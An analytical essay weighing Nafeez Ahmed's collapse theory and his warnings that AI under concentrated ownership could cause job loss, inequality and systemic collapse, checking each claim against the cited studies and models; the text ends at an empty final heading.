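# Nafeez Ahmed on AI, inequality, job loss and the risk of civilisational collapse

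## Ahmed's theory of civilisational collapse

Nafeez Mosaddeq Ahmed is a British systems theorist and investigative journalist who argues that industrial civilisation is breaking down and will either collapse or give way to a new kind of society. Since 2023 he has extended this argument to artificial intelligence (AI), warning that deploying AI within today's centralised political and economic order could concentrate power and make collapse more likely. His warning depends on a theory of collapse that he had already been developing for more than a decade.

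Ahmed first set out his theory in *A User's Guide to the Crisis of Civilization* (2010), a book on how climate change, energy depletion, food shortages, financial instability, terrorism and militarisation feed one another. In *Failing States, Collapsing Systems* (2017), he traced recent wars and state failures to environmental and energy stress. He later worked as a research editor at RethinkX, which forecasts how new technologies displace old ones. The theory took its current form in a paper for the journal *Foresight*, *“Planetary phase shift” as a new systems framework* (2024). "Planetary phase shift" is his term for how industrial civilisation is now moving towards either collapse or a new form.

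Two versions of that paper circulate, and they differ in places, sometimes on important points. Ahmed put a draft online in early 2024 under the title *‘Global Phase Shift’ as a New Systems Framework for Collective Intelligence*. He revised it several times during peer review, as he recounts in *The Planetary Phase Shift*, and the journal published the final text that November. The P2P Foundation's *Five Foundational Sectors of Civilization* reproduces long passages of the published version.

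### From forests to civilisations

The core of the theory is the adaptive cycle, the ecologist C. S. Holling's four-stage model of how ecosystems change. Ahmed explains it in the draft using the example of a forest. In the growth stage, new trees spread quickly over cleared ground and use whatever resources are free. As the vegetation thickens, the forest enters the conservation stage, in which growth slows and the links between species multiply. The forest becomes efficient and stable, but only within the narrow range of conditions to which it has adapted. When those conditions change, the forest enters the release stage, in which it collapses to a simpler state and frees its stored materials and energy. In the reorganisation stage, new combinations of species take over the clearing and build with what the old forest left behind, and a new cycle can begin.

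In the second stage, the forest becomes brittle because it has become efficient, so a shock that a young forest would absorb can bring down a mature one. Ahmed thinks industrial civilisation has become brittle in the same way, and the published paper dates the stages roughly as follows.

| Stage | Period | What Ahmed counts as evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth | From about the 15th century | Colonial conquest, printing, then coal and steel |
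| Conservation | From 1945, with signs of stability up to 2000 | Central control of fossil fuels, global markets, confidence that liberal capitalism had won for good |
| Release | From 2000–2020 | Financial, environmental, energy and food crises at the same time |
| Reorganisation | Beginning now | Solar power, batteries, electric vehicles, new food technologies, AI |

Ahmed places the present in the release stage, with reorganisation already beginning, mainly because today's crises are happening at the same time. He argues that earlier crises stayed within a region or a sector such as oil. He also says recessions have grown longer and deeper, which he interprets as "critical slowing down", the slower recovery from shocks that some systems show as they near a tipping point. The slowing-down curve in the draft comes from British data, which is weak support for the published paper's suggestion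 that the world may face an "unprecedented global economic collapse".

### The falling energy return of fossil fuels

The most concrete evidence concerns energy. Energy return on investment (EROI) is the energy a source delivers divided by the energy spent to obtain it. What remains for society is

net energy = gross energy × (1 − 1/EROI)

Producers use 5% of their output to get more when the return is 20, 10% when it is 10, 25% when it is 4 and 50% when it is 2. So a falling return has little effect for a long time, until it is low enough that each further drop takes up a much larger share of output.

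Ahmed reports that the energy return on fossil fuels peaked around the 1960s and has since fallen by almost half. He writes in both versions that by 2030 the oil industry will consume about 25% of the energy it produces, and by 2050 about 50%, which he calls impossible to sustain. He links the decline to slower economic growth since the 1970s, to the debt that governments and firms took on to compensate, and to the 2008 crash.

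The oil projection comes from Delannoy and colleagues (2021), in *Peak oil and the low-carbon energy transition*. They took an industry forecast of world oil production up to 2050, converted it into energy, and subtracted the energy used in production under 39 scenarios for how energy returns might change. They estimated that production used 15.5% of the energy output at the time of writing and would use 50% by 2050, so Ahmed has the later figure right. The 25% figure is also theirs, but they give it for 2024, which is hard to reconcile with 15.5% in 2021. Their peak in net energy (415 petajoules a day, in 2024) is about 25% below their peak in gross energy (551, in 2034), so the figure may come from comparing two different years. Steady exponential growth from 15.5% in 2021 to 50% in 2050 would give about 22% in 2030, so Ahmed's date reasonably fits the trend, although it differs from the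 one in the paper.

The larger problem is that the study by Delannoy and colleagues gives good reason to think that oil will take more energy to produce, but much less reason to think that a civilisation is in its release stage. They warn that their scenarios "will in all likeliness not depict reality", and the forecast they used assumes that demand for oil continues as usual. They also don't treat it as impossible for production to use energy equal to 50% of oil's output, since in their projection the world is still producing oil at that level in 2050. They doubt that a fast worldwide move to low-carbon energy is feasible, because the move itself needs cheap oil. This counts against the hopeful half of Ahmed's theory, in which clean energy arrives quickly enough to support a new civilisation. The Club of Rome's *Will authoritarianism derail the shift to a postmaterialist civilisation?* (2024)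 presents his argument that returns on clean energy are rising while those on fossil fuels fall.

### How disruption feeds on itself

Costlier energy does not by itself bring down a state. The 2017 book supplies the link, in the form of a loop that Ahmed restates in a later essay, *The Planetary Phase Shift Framework*:

1. Environmental disruption, under which he includes climate change, energy depletion and shortages of food and water, destabilises a society through economic collapse, unrest, migration or war.
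2. The state responds with force: crackdowns, counterterrorism, military intervention.
3. Force acts on the symptoms, so the causes go untreated. They may even get worse, for instance when a government drills for more oil to revive growth.
4. The disruption deepens and destabilises the society further.

Syria is one of the book's main cases. A severe drought between 2006 and 2010 ruined crops and drove rural families off the land. Syria's oil production had peaked, so the government was losing export revenue just when it needed money to respond. Protests broke out in 2011, the Assad government repressed them, and the United States, Russia and regional powers joined the war that followed. None of them was fighting over the water supply, but the war wrecked much of the infrastructure needed for a recovery. In a passage quoted in Resilience's *Fake News, Failed States*, the book extends the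 point to Iraq and Yemen, where instability held back work on water, energy and food.

The later steps of the loop are easy to accept in this case, since a country at war does not repair its irrigation. But scholars disagree about the first step, which is how far the drought caused the war. Critics of the climate explanation question how many people the drought displaced and whether they had much to do with the first protests, and they put more weight on the government's own farming and water policies. Ahmed writes cautiously that climate change played "at least an indirect role". But the book's cases are countries where violence had already broken out. Finding out how much drought and falling oil revenue add to the risk of war would also require looking at countries that suffered both and stayed at peace.

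### Production system and organising system

Ahmed thinks disruption could lead to renewal rather than collapse. He bases this on a distinction that James Arbib and Tony Seba of RethinkX draw between a society's production system and its organising system. The production system is the set of technologies by which a society produces energy, food, transport, materials and information. The organising system is everything that directs those technologies, including government, economic arrangements, culture and values. It determines what a society does with the capabilities its production system provides, who owns the technologies and who benefits from them.

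Ahmed uses printing as his historical example. Printed books displaced manuscripts within decades and broke the hold of church and state over information. Ideas about science, religion and government then spread and changed Europe's organising system. He argues in the draft that medieval institutions could never have managed industrial production without that change. He also thinks Arbib and Seba leave out a major part of the history, because conquest in the Americas and the slave trade supplied much of the capital for England's industrial revolution. The new technology therefore developed within power relations that determined who bore the burden.

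Ahmed argues that a civilisation risks collapse when its organising system no longer fits its production system. New technologies spread, but institutions that evolved to manage the old ones cannot direct them, and people defend those institutions all the harder because they are failing. His whole argument about AI follows this pattern. He sees danger when an old organising system controls a powerful new production system. He does not consider any technology good or bad in itself, and in the draft he rejects both techno-optimism and techno-pessimism.

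The distinction also explains why Ahmed objects to the word "polycrisis", the usual term for interacting crises that together do more harm than the sum of their separate harms. A heading in his later essay reads "It's not a ‘polycrisis’ – it's one crisis". He argues that climate change, financial crashes and food shortages all follow from the way industrial society obtains energy, produces wealth and distributes power. If he is right, governments that treat each crisis separately will fail at all of them, and only rebuilding the organising system can work.

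People who speak of a polycrisis already accept that the crises make one another worse. Ahmed makes the stronger claim that they also have a common cause. Evidence that the crises interact cannot establish this, because a drought can aggravate a debt crisis without the two sharing an origin. His vocabulary is also inconsistent, since the published paper describes the years after 2000 as "a series of escalating polycrises".

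### Law, model or metaphor

Ahmed wavers on how far to rely on the adaptive cycle. In the draft he calls it "not simply a useful conceptual model" but a framework that captures basic physical processes from cells to societies. Later in the draft he warns against using it rigidly to sort a civilisation's history into stages.

Ecologists have also argued over the standing of the adaptive cycle. In *Quantifying the adaptive cycle*, Angeler, Allen and colleagues (2015) tested predictions from the cycle on phytoplankton, which are microscopic drifting algae. The predictions held, and the researchers saw this as a way to move the cycle "from a metaphor to a framework". Sundstrom and Allen (2019) go further by proposing that adaptive cycles are real dynamics of systems, with indicators that researchers could measure. Ahmed cites them in the draft for the stronger claim that such indicators can now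 quantify the cycle at every scale, in national economies and the world economy as well as in ecosystems.

Plankton communities turn over quickly, so a researcher can make a prediction and check it against many cycles. This isn't possible with global industrial civilisation, because there is only one and it has not completed a cycle. Ahmed points to studies that fit the model to the Maya and other past societies, but those researchers already knew how the societies had ended when they fitted the model. The adaptive cycle is for now a metaphor when applied to industrial civilisation as a whole, though it may be a fruitful one. Parts of the theory, such as the figures on energy returns, can be judged separately on their own evidence.

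The theory allows for both good and bad outcomes, so the outcome can't show whether it is right. In *Superabundance is Coming*, an article about the paper, Ahmed writes that the emerging system could turn out "positive or negative, evolutionary or regressive". The timing is also loose. In the draft, the transformation happens over the next two decades, while in the later essay it may stretch across the 21st century. That essay also places civilisation in "late conservation" in one passage and in release in another.

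Some observations would still count against Ahmed's theory. If recessions became shorter and milder while the return on fossil fuels kept falling, the link between energy and instability would look weak. If ordinary policy brought one of the great crises under control without changing the political order, that would weaken his claim that the crises are all one crisis. The most damaging observation would be a society that replaced fossil fuels, automated much of its work, kept its centralised institutions and remained stable for decades, because the theory implies that this should not happen.

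Ahmed has not turned any of this into a numerical forecast. He concedes in the later essay that the phase shift would be difficult to quantify even for many of the most robust models that couple human societies to the earth system. He instead suggests a "phase shift index" that would combine energy returns, temperature, biodiversity, inequality, trust and the spread of key technologies. The index could not show him to be wrong unless someone decided in advance how to weight these measures and what reading would signal collapse.

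### Where AI comes in

Ahmed treats AI as one of several new technologies in this scheme, alongside solar power, batteries, electric vehicles and precision fermentation (using microbes to brew proteins). In the draft he counts it as the fifth great information revolution, after writing, printing, digital computing and the internet, and says its growth depends on a surplus of clean electricity. He expects AI to speed up change in energy, transport and food.

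The published paper describes two possible outcomes. AI and robotics could remove the limit that human labour places on production and create an economy without scarcity. Within the present economic order, however, that abundance could be "constrained and monopolised by a highly centralised elite", or mass unemployment could cut the transition short. The draft describes the choice more neutrally, as between ownership for the benefit of a few and decentralisation for the benefit of all.

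AI fits Ahmed's scheme less neatly than a solar panel does. He classes it as information, which is part of the production system, but the published paper also includes polarisation, filter bubbles and the loss of a shared sense of reality in that category, and these are failures of the organising system. AI belongs to both systems because it shapes what people believe and how institutions make decisions. In its statement on the paper, the Club of Rome counts AI among technologies that are "inherently networked and decentralised" and that old hierarchies cannot govern. If that were true of AI, an elite would find it hard to monopolise, and the published paper's warning would be much weaker.

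## Job losses and inequality under concentrated ownership

Whether an elite could monopolise AI depends partly on what AI costs to build and to use. Falling costs are also where Ahmed, in *AI and the Global Phase-Shift*, an essay from 2023, begins his argument about jobs. It runs as follows:

1. The cost of training and running AI falls steeply every year.
2. As AI gets cheaper it spreads along an S-curve, slowly at first and then very quickly, and reaches mass adoption within 10 to 15 years.
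3. Better AI makes self-driving vehicles practical in the early 2030s.
4. Engineers adapt the sensing and navigation technology in those vehicles for robots, which start to replace manual workers rapidly from the late 2030s.
5. If today's economic order survives, the gains go to those who already hold wealth and power, and the people whose work has disappeared become a "vast new global underclass".

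Ahmed says only a global catastrophe could stop the spread of AI, but he thinks a society that reorganised its economy could use robots without creating an underclass.

### What gets cheaper

Ahmed takes his cost figures from ARK Invest, an American investment firm that specialises in new technologies. In an episode of ARK Invest's *FYI* podcast, the firm put the cost of training a language model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3 at $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022, a fall of almost 70% a year. It expected a 70% annual fall to continue through 2030. Eight more years at that rate give

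$450,000 × (1 − 0.70)^8 ≈ $30

which is the figure Ahmed quotes. He describes ARK's curves as "stunning empirical confirmation" that AI will reach mass adoption, although ARK was extending a two-year fall by another eight years. As Fortune (2023) reported, the firm's forecasts lean heavily on Wright's Law, the rule that a product gets cheaper by a steady percentage each time its total output doubles. For costs to fall by the same percentage every year, output has to keep doubling at the same pace.

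The $30 is also the price of matching a model that was already three years old when Ahmed wrote and will be ten years old by 2030. The leading companies spend their money on better models, which have become far more expensive to train.

| Year | Estimated cost of training a new model | Cost of matching GPT-3, at ARK's rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | GPT-2: $50,000 | |
| 2020 | GPT-3: $4.6 million | $4.6 million |
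| 2022 | PaLM: $8 million | $450,000 |
| 2023 | GPT-4: over $100 million | $135,000 |
| 2030 | | $30 |

The estimates for GPT-2 and Google's PaLM come from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The GPT-4 figure is vague and comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as reported by Fortune (2024). Training costs were rising before these models were built. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimated that the computing cost of a training run roughly tripled every year between 2009 and 2022.

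The two trends are compatible, because the progress that makes an old model cheap also lets a company with a large budget train a much better one. ARK predicted that the cost of running a chatbot would fall too, from about one cent a query to $650 for a billion queries. At that price almost anyone could use AI, but they would still be renting it. Ahmed compares the expected volume of queries with the 8.5 billion searches that Google processes each day, and Google illustrates the problem well, because billions of people search for free on an engine that one company owns. His pessimistic scenario requires both cheap use and concentrated ownership, but the cost curves he cites are evidence only for cheap use.

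### From S-curves to robots

Ahmed's view of adoption comes from Tony Seba of RethinkX, who argues that a new technology wipes out the old one once it is ten times cheaper. A common formula for an S-curve is

share of users = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where t is time, L is the ceiling, k sets the speed and m is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling.

Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, cites a US Census Bureau survey in which 3.7% of firms used AI to produce goods and services in September 2023, and about 10% did by late 2025. The number of jobs at stake depends on where adoption levels off, which is very hard to predict from such early data. If every firm eventually uses AI, a curve through those two points reaches half of firms around 2030 and 90% around 2034, which fits Ahmed's range. But a curve that levels off at 40% of firms also passes through both points.

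Seba's forecasts have a mixed record, as Ahmed admits in the 2024 draft. In 2014 Seba expected the number of American solar installations to grow from 300,000 to 20 million by 2022. It grew quickly, but only to 3.6 million, less than a fifth of the forecast. Seba and Arbib also expected self-driving cars too soon. Ahmed thinks the solar forecast was wrong because Seba allows too little for social and political barriers, and the same barriers could delay robots.

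Adam Dorr, RethinkX's director of research, connects self-driving vehicles to robots. A self-driving car has to model its surroundings from sensor data and move through them safely. Dorr argues that driving is the breakthrough because a machine with this ability could soon learn many other kinds of physical work. Ahmed's dates for self-driving vehicles have changed. In the 2023 essay, he starts from a 2019 estimate that self-driving performance doubles every 16 months, which implied full autonomy around 2035, and moves the date up to the early 2030s because AI in general is improving. In the 2024 draft, he expects safe self-driving vehicles to be ready for the road between 2030 and 2035 at the earliest, and in wide use between 2040 and 2045. If robots have to wait until self-driving vehicles are common, the replacement of manual workers is delayed until the 2040s.

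Driverless taxis have arrived sooner than the draft predicted, in a limited form. Waymo, a sister company of Google, began offering the public rides without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other American cities, but its cars still operate only within chosen areas. General-purpose robots are further behind. Companies are testing them in factories and warehouses, mostly on narrow tasks, and there is no sign yet of the mass replacement of manual workers that Ahmed expects.

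### Office work

In 2023, Ahmed wrote that "there simply isn't sufficient data to form hard conclusions" about whether AI would take office or creative jobs, and mentioned studies suggesting that it would help skilled workers such as software developers more than replace them. In the 2024 draft, he took the firmer view that AI was "unlikely to disrupt more complex forms of labour" in most areas of employment. He cites no employment study for the change, but it fits his doubts about whether AI can reason as people do.

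His main evidence in 2023 was *Generative AI at Work*, a study of customer support by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. A software company gave its support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. It introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. Among 5,179 agents, the assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 14% on average. Novice and low-skilled agents improved by 34%, while experienced agents barely improved. The researchers see the assistant partly as a way of spreading the best agents' methods to everyone else, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026), a review of research on AI and early careers.

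The study's design provides good evidence that the assistant caused the improvement. But the study measured output per agent in one company, so it provides little evidence of how many agents companies will want. If novices resolve 34% more issues an hour, a company can take on more work, or do the same work with about a quarter fewer novices. Ahmed found the result counterintuitive because the least skilled gained most, but the result is compatible with a loss of junior jobs.

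### Which jobs have gone so far

The early signs of disruption are in offices, the reverse of the order Ahmed expected. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, published a report on missing white-collar jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) gives the report's main figures. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if the growth of 2005–2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that most of the missing workers were never hired.

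In March 2026, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist described a shortage of blue-collar labour while AI was beginning to eliminate office jobs (Levanon, 2026).

The estimate of missing jobs depends on the baseline trend. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon counted twice as many by projecting forward the 2015–2019 growth of a different group of sectors. The cause is also uncertain. According to the November report, higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this explanation. Employment in the core white-collar sectors peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT that same month, too late for AI to have started the decline.

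Payroll records give a more detailed picture. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers in exposed jobs are therefore

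1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

below where they would be if they had kept pace. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and firms opened it mainly by hiring fewer young people.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive and decline to say that AI caused them, but there are decent reasons to suspect it did. The gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations. The losses also fall mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly assists the worker. But the gap shrinks when the researchers control for education, it is smaller in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before generative AI.

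The same problem affects *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper based on government employment records. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Hiring dropped immediately, although hardly any firms were using AI then. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) notes that, after adjustment, part of the trend may have begun before ChatGPT's release.

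Studies of the whole workforce mostly find that AI has had little or no effect on employment. Brookings describes research with Yale's Budget Lab that found the mix of occupations broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. In the Census survey that Tabarrok cites, 95.7% of firms reported in the winter of 2025–26 that AI had not changed the size of their workforce, and the rest were split almost evenly between growth and cuts. These findings are consistent with the payroll study, in which total employment rose by 6% and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%. Workers under 26 in exposed jobs are a small group, so a national average can hide a serious problem for them.

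Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can help show whether AI causes job losses. Kharazian (2026), in *We can finally say AI isn’t killing jobs*, reports such a comparison for more than 21,000 American firms, using data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Firms that invested heavily in AI increased their headcount by about 10% over two years, and their entry-level headcount by 12%. But these firms were already growing faster than the others, and they may also have taken business, and therefore jobs, from competitors. Companies' own explanations for layoffs are no better as evidence. Economists at SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, suspect that some firms that blame AI are really freeing up cash to invest in it, or undoing earlier over-hiring.

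These studies count against the order in Ahmed's forecast. A language model can draft a report without sensing or moving through its surroundings, so automating office work didn't depend on first developing self-driving cars. I don't think the studies show that AI has caused mass unemployment, or that they rule out harm to young office workers.

### The underclass

Ahmed never says how large the underclass would be or exactly who would belong to it. His reasoning seems to be that most people live by selling their labour, and when a machine can do the work for less, only the machine's owner has anything left to sell. He finds it hard to imagine such a society avoiding collapse.

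Economists usually reply that displaced workers find new work. Machines make some goods cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, and employers need workers to provide them. Ahmed accepts that this happened in the past, writing that the decline of farm labour transformed employment without permanently eliminating it and that industrial education helped people into the new jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise attribute continued employment and rising wages in earlier waves of technology to the generality of human abilities. By their explanation, the economists' reply holds only if people can still do useful things that machines can't do more cheaply.

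Even if enough new jobs appear, many workers may struggle to get them. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that the American economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. About 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) might still have to change occupation, and only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid 40% of jobs, while most of the growth is in better-paid work that usually requires a credential.

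Ahmed's 2024 argument that complex work is mostly safe is in tension with his conclusion about a permanent underclass, because manual workers who lose their jobs could move into complex work if they can retrain. A permanent underclass becomes much more likely if AI takes office work as well. The white-collar evidence therefore weakens his timetable, but it would strengthen his conclusion if AI turned out to be the cause and the losses spread beyond the young. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, so it is of little use in judging whether such an underclass would be global.

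### Basic income or ownership

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Ahmed calls it a "band aid" because it would relieve the underclass without changing who owns the machines. People would receive just enough "to manage their existence and avoid a global uprising".

Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, doubts UBI for a different reason. Irwin and Brown report that he argues governments should aim for full employment instead of compensating people for lost jobs. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions, which someone living on a government payment cannot do. His plan works only while there are still useful jobs for people.

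The case for UBI is stronger than Ahmed allows. A government could start paying it while ownership was still concentrated. It would reach people whichever jobs disappeared first, which matters because forecasts of which jobs will go first are so unreliable. It would also make bad jobs easier to turn down. A UBI scheme could broaden ownership too. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend since 1982 from a state fund built on oil revenue. A public fund that held shares in AI companies could pay for a basic income in the same way, though its recipients might still have no say in what those companies did.

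Ahmed's own remedy is to spread ownership of production. He expects the new technologies to make "individuals, households and businesses" owners and producers of energy, food, information and transport, which would blur the line between capital and labour. A family with solar panels and a battery, for instance, would get part of its living from equipment it owned. He thinks the best designs for these technologies favour distributed networks over central control. This is plausible for solar power, which works well in small units, and perhaps for food brewed locally by precision fermentation. But a family without savings or a roof of its own can't buy panels, so somebody else would have to pay for its first equipment.

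AI is the hardest case. Information is on Ahmed's list, but neither the 2023 essay nor the 2024 draft explains how ordinary people would come to own AI. He calls for new values, governance structures and "economic protocols", but doesn't specify what the protocols would do. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the closest thing to a solar panel because a town or a cooperative can use one without a developer's permission. The town or cooperative would still need computers to run the model, and would depend on someone else to pay for training the next version. Publicly owned computing centres could do some of that training, but this would give more power to the state, which Ahmed also distrusts when it is centralised. Without some arrangement of this kind, a household could produce its own electricity and food and still rent the AI that ran its equipment from one of a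 few companies.

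## From concentrated power to systemic collapse

A society could rent its AI from a few companies for a long time without collapsing, but Ahmed suggests three ways concentrated control of AI might bring collapse closer. He argues at length that the people who control AI could distort what societies know about the crises they face. He discusses the other two, conflict over inequality and AI's dependence on energy, much more briefly.

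### Information in few hands

In his 2023 essay *AI doomers are wrong. The 'existential threat' is about who controls information*, Ahmed starts from the idea that a society can respond to a crisis only if its people and institutions roughly understand what is happening. AI lets whoever controls it influence beliefs cheaply and on a large scale. If companies and governments use that power to protect their own positions, people will misjudge crises or blame one another for them. Ahmed fears that AI deployed in the present order would strengthen ideologies that justify violence against minorities, women and indigenous people. With ecological, energy and economic crises converging at the same time, he thinks the result could be a new dark age or collapse.

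Ahmed treats the internet as a precedent. In his other 2023 essay, he writes that it let almost anybody publish to millions of people, but a few large platforms came to dominate what people see. Societies now exchange far more information than before without getting better at making decisions together. He calls this a new information bottleneck, a point at which a society cannot grow or adapt further without better ways of processing information. He leaves open whether AI will ease the bottleneck or make it worse.

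Part of this argument is convincing. Oil companies spent years funding doubt about climate science, which is the sort of manipulation Ahmed has in mind, and AI would have made it cheaper. But governments have had good summaries of that science since 1990, and emissions have kept rising. Societies can understand a crisis well enough and still fail to act because action is expensive or powerful groups would lose by it.

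### The Santa Fe study

Ahmed supports the idea of a bottleneck with Santa Fe Institute research on "over 400 societies". He reports that societies reaching a certain size had to develop new information systems, such as writing or currency. Only a few succeeded, and the rest stopped expanding and then regressed or collapsed.

The research is by Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*. They used Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological evidence, to study 285 polities, such as chiefdoms, states and empires, in 30 regions from the Neolithic to just before industrialisation. Ahmed's figure seems to come from the study's 414 data points, which outnumber the polities because some polities appear in more than one century.

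The researchers applied principal component analysis to nine measures, including population, territory, levels of hierarchy, writing and money. This method finds the combinations of measures that account for most of the differences between cases. The first component accounts for 77% of the variation and rises as a society becomes larger and more complex in almost every respect. The second accounts for only 6%. It rises with writing, texts and money and falls with population and territory, so it indicates whether a society's information systems are growing faster than its population and territory.

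As the first component increases, the average of the second falls, then rises, then falls again. Shin and colleagues conclude that societies first grow mainly in size, then improve their writing, records and money, and then grow in size again. They call the two turning points the Scale Threshold and the Information Threshold.

This supports Ahmed's claim that weak information systems can stop a society from growing. Cahokia, a large Native American settlement near modern St Louis, came close to the Scale Threshold around 1200 but never crossed it, and the researchers suspect that poor information processing limited the size of societies in the Americas. The study doesn't support his claim about collapse. The researchers consider whether some societies might have collapsed because their information systems lagged behind, but say Seshat has too little data to tell. Societies also often got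 past this limit, since information systems improved almost universally in the Old World regions they studied.

The comparison with the present is even looser. Tim Kohler, one of the researchers, says in Washington State University's *Information tech played key role in ancient civilization growth* that early writing and coinage were comparable in importance to the internet. But ancient societies lacked ways of storing and recording information, and Ahmed says that today's bottleneck is different and that more storage won't solve it. A study of writing and money can't show that the world is near a new threshold, or what would happen if the world failed to cross it.

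### Experiments on persuasion

Experiments provide more direct evidence on manipulation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the minds of nearly 77,000 people in Britain across 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, while tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive models filled their conversations with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

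That is worrying for public knowledge. But the researchers also trained a small open model to be about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a leading commercial model of the time. If small organisations can do this, manipulation may come from many competing groups, which is a different danger from the one Ahmed describes. It could damage public understanding without anyone being in control.

The experiments measured how opinions changed among people who had agreed to take part in a study. Political campaigns must first get people's attention, so AI may change fewer minds in an election than it did in the experiments. The experiments also do not show that AI has made a society worse at recognising or handling a crisis, as Ahmed's argument requires.

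### Inequality and the HANDY model

Ahmed's argument about inequality is much shorter. He expects "conflict and economic dislocation" to bring down a society with a vast underclass, but he doesn't explain how the conflict would start or why the people in power would lose.

He had reported on a more detailed account of inequality and collapse nine years earlier, in the Guardian. Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, adapted a standard model of predators and prey, with people as the predators and nature as the prey. Their model has four variables: the number of commoners (C), the number of elites (E), nature (N) and accumulated wealth (W). In simplified notation, the equations are

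dC/dt = (birth rate − death rate of commoners) × C

dE/dt = (birth rate − death rate of elites) × E

dN/dt = γN(λ − N) − δCN

dW/dt = δCN − consumption by both classes

Nature regrows at a rate set by γ, up to a maximum of λ. Each commoner turns nature into wealth at rate δ. Elites produce nothing, but each consumes κ times as much as a commoner.

When wealth falls below a threshold, everyone's consumption shrinks in the same proportion. Commoners live at subsistence level, so they begin to starve immediately, while elites consume far more and starve later. In the standard settings, both classes have a birth rate of 3% a year and a death rate of 1%, which rises towards 7% in a famine. The two rates are equal when a person consumes two-thirds of subsistence, so each class starts to shrink when wealth drops to the following share of the threshold.

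| Elite consumption as a multiple of commoners' (κ) | Commoners start to shrink | Elites start to shrink |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 67% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 67% | 0.67% |

The gap produces what Motesharrei and colleagues call a collapse through loss of labour. Elites keep multiplying and consuming while commoners die. With fewer workers to produce wealth, the remaining wealth runs out and the elites starve too. The researchers suggest the Maya of Yucatán as a possible example. The other kind of collapse begins when people exhaust natural resources, and it can happen even in an equal society.

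Inequality leads to the first kind of collapse partly because the model gives elites and commoners the same birth rate. The elite population is therefore still growing when commoners are only replacing themselves, so an unequal society never reaches a stable state. A small group that owned most of the world's AI would not necessarily grow in this way. The model also has no uprising that could remove an elite from power. Motesharrei and colleagues treat riots, rebellions and wars only as causes of population decline. HANDY therefore can't support Ahmed's claim that an underclass would bring a society down through conflict.

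### The argument over Ahmed's report

Ahmed's article of 14 March 2014 spread around the world. It opened by describing the research as "sponsored by Nasa's Goddard Space Flight Center". Six days later, NASA stated that the study "was not solicited, directed or reviewed by NASA", as Wall reports in *NASA Clarifies Its Role in Civilization-Collapse Study*. The researchers had used tools developed for a separate NASA activity.

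The science journalist Kloor, in *About that Popular Guardian Story on the Collapse of Industrial Civilization*, accused Ahmed of deceptively exaggerating the NASA connection and complained that the article quoted no independent experts. Ahmed (2014), in *The "Nasa collapse study" controversy*, rejected the charge of deception and called the story "part-Nasa-funded". A later version of his report, reposted by MAHB, a Stanford-hosted network on environmental threats, says that a minor NASA grant paid for the model and that the researchers did the study independently.

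Kloor was right that the original wording gave the study an authority it didn't have, and the later wording is much better. His complaint about independent experts is more serious, because readers needed help judging how much a four-equation model could show about industrial civilisation. Motesharrei and colleagues present HANDY as a tool for thought experiments rather than a description of actual cases.

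### What automation does to the model

Ahmed does not apply HANDY to AI in his 2023 essays, so the following comparison is not his. In the model, only commoners produce wealth, which is why the elites die out after the workers do. Automation removes that assumption. If M stands for machines, each doing the work of one commoner, production becomes

δ(C + M)N

When M is large, losing commoners hardly reduces wealth, so the elites can go on consuming. The loss of labour then no longer causes a collapse.

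Society could still collapse by exhausting nature, and that collapse could be worse. In the original model, a famine reduces the number of workers and may give nature time to recover. Machines don't starve, so they would keep using up resources until their owners stopped them or the resources ran out. With automation, HANDY gives some support to Ahmed's ecological fears but not to his view that an underclass would make society unsustainable.

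### Could an unequal order last?

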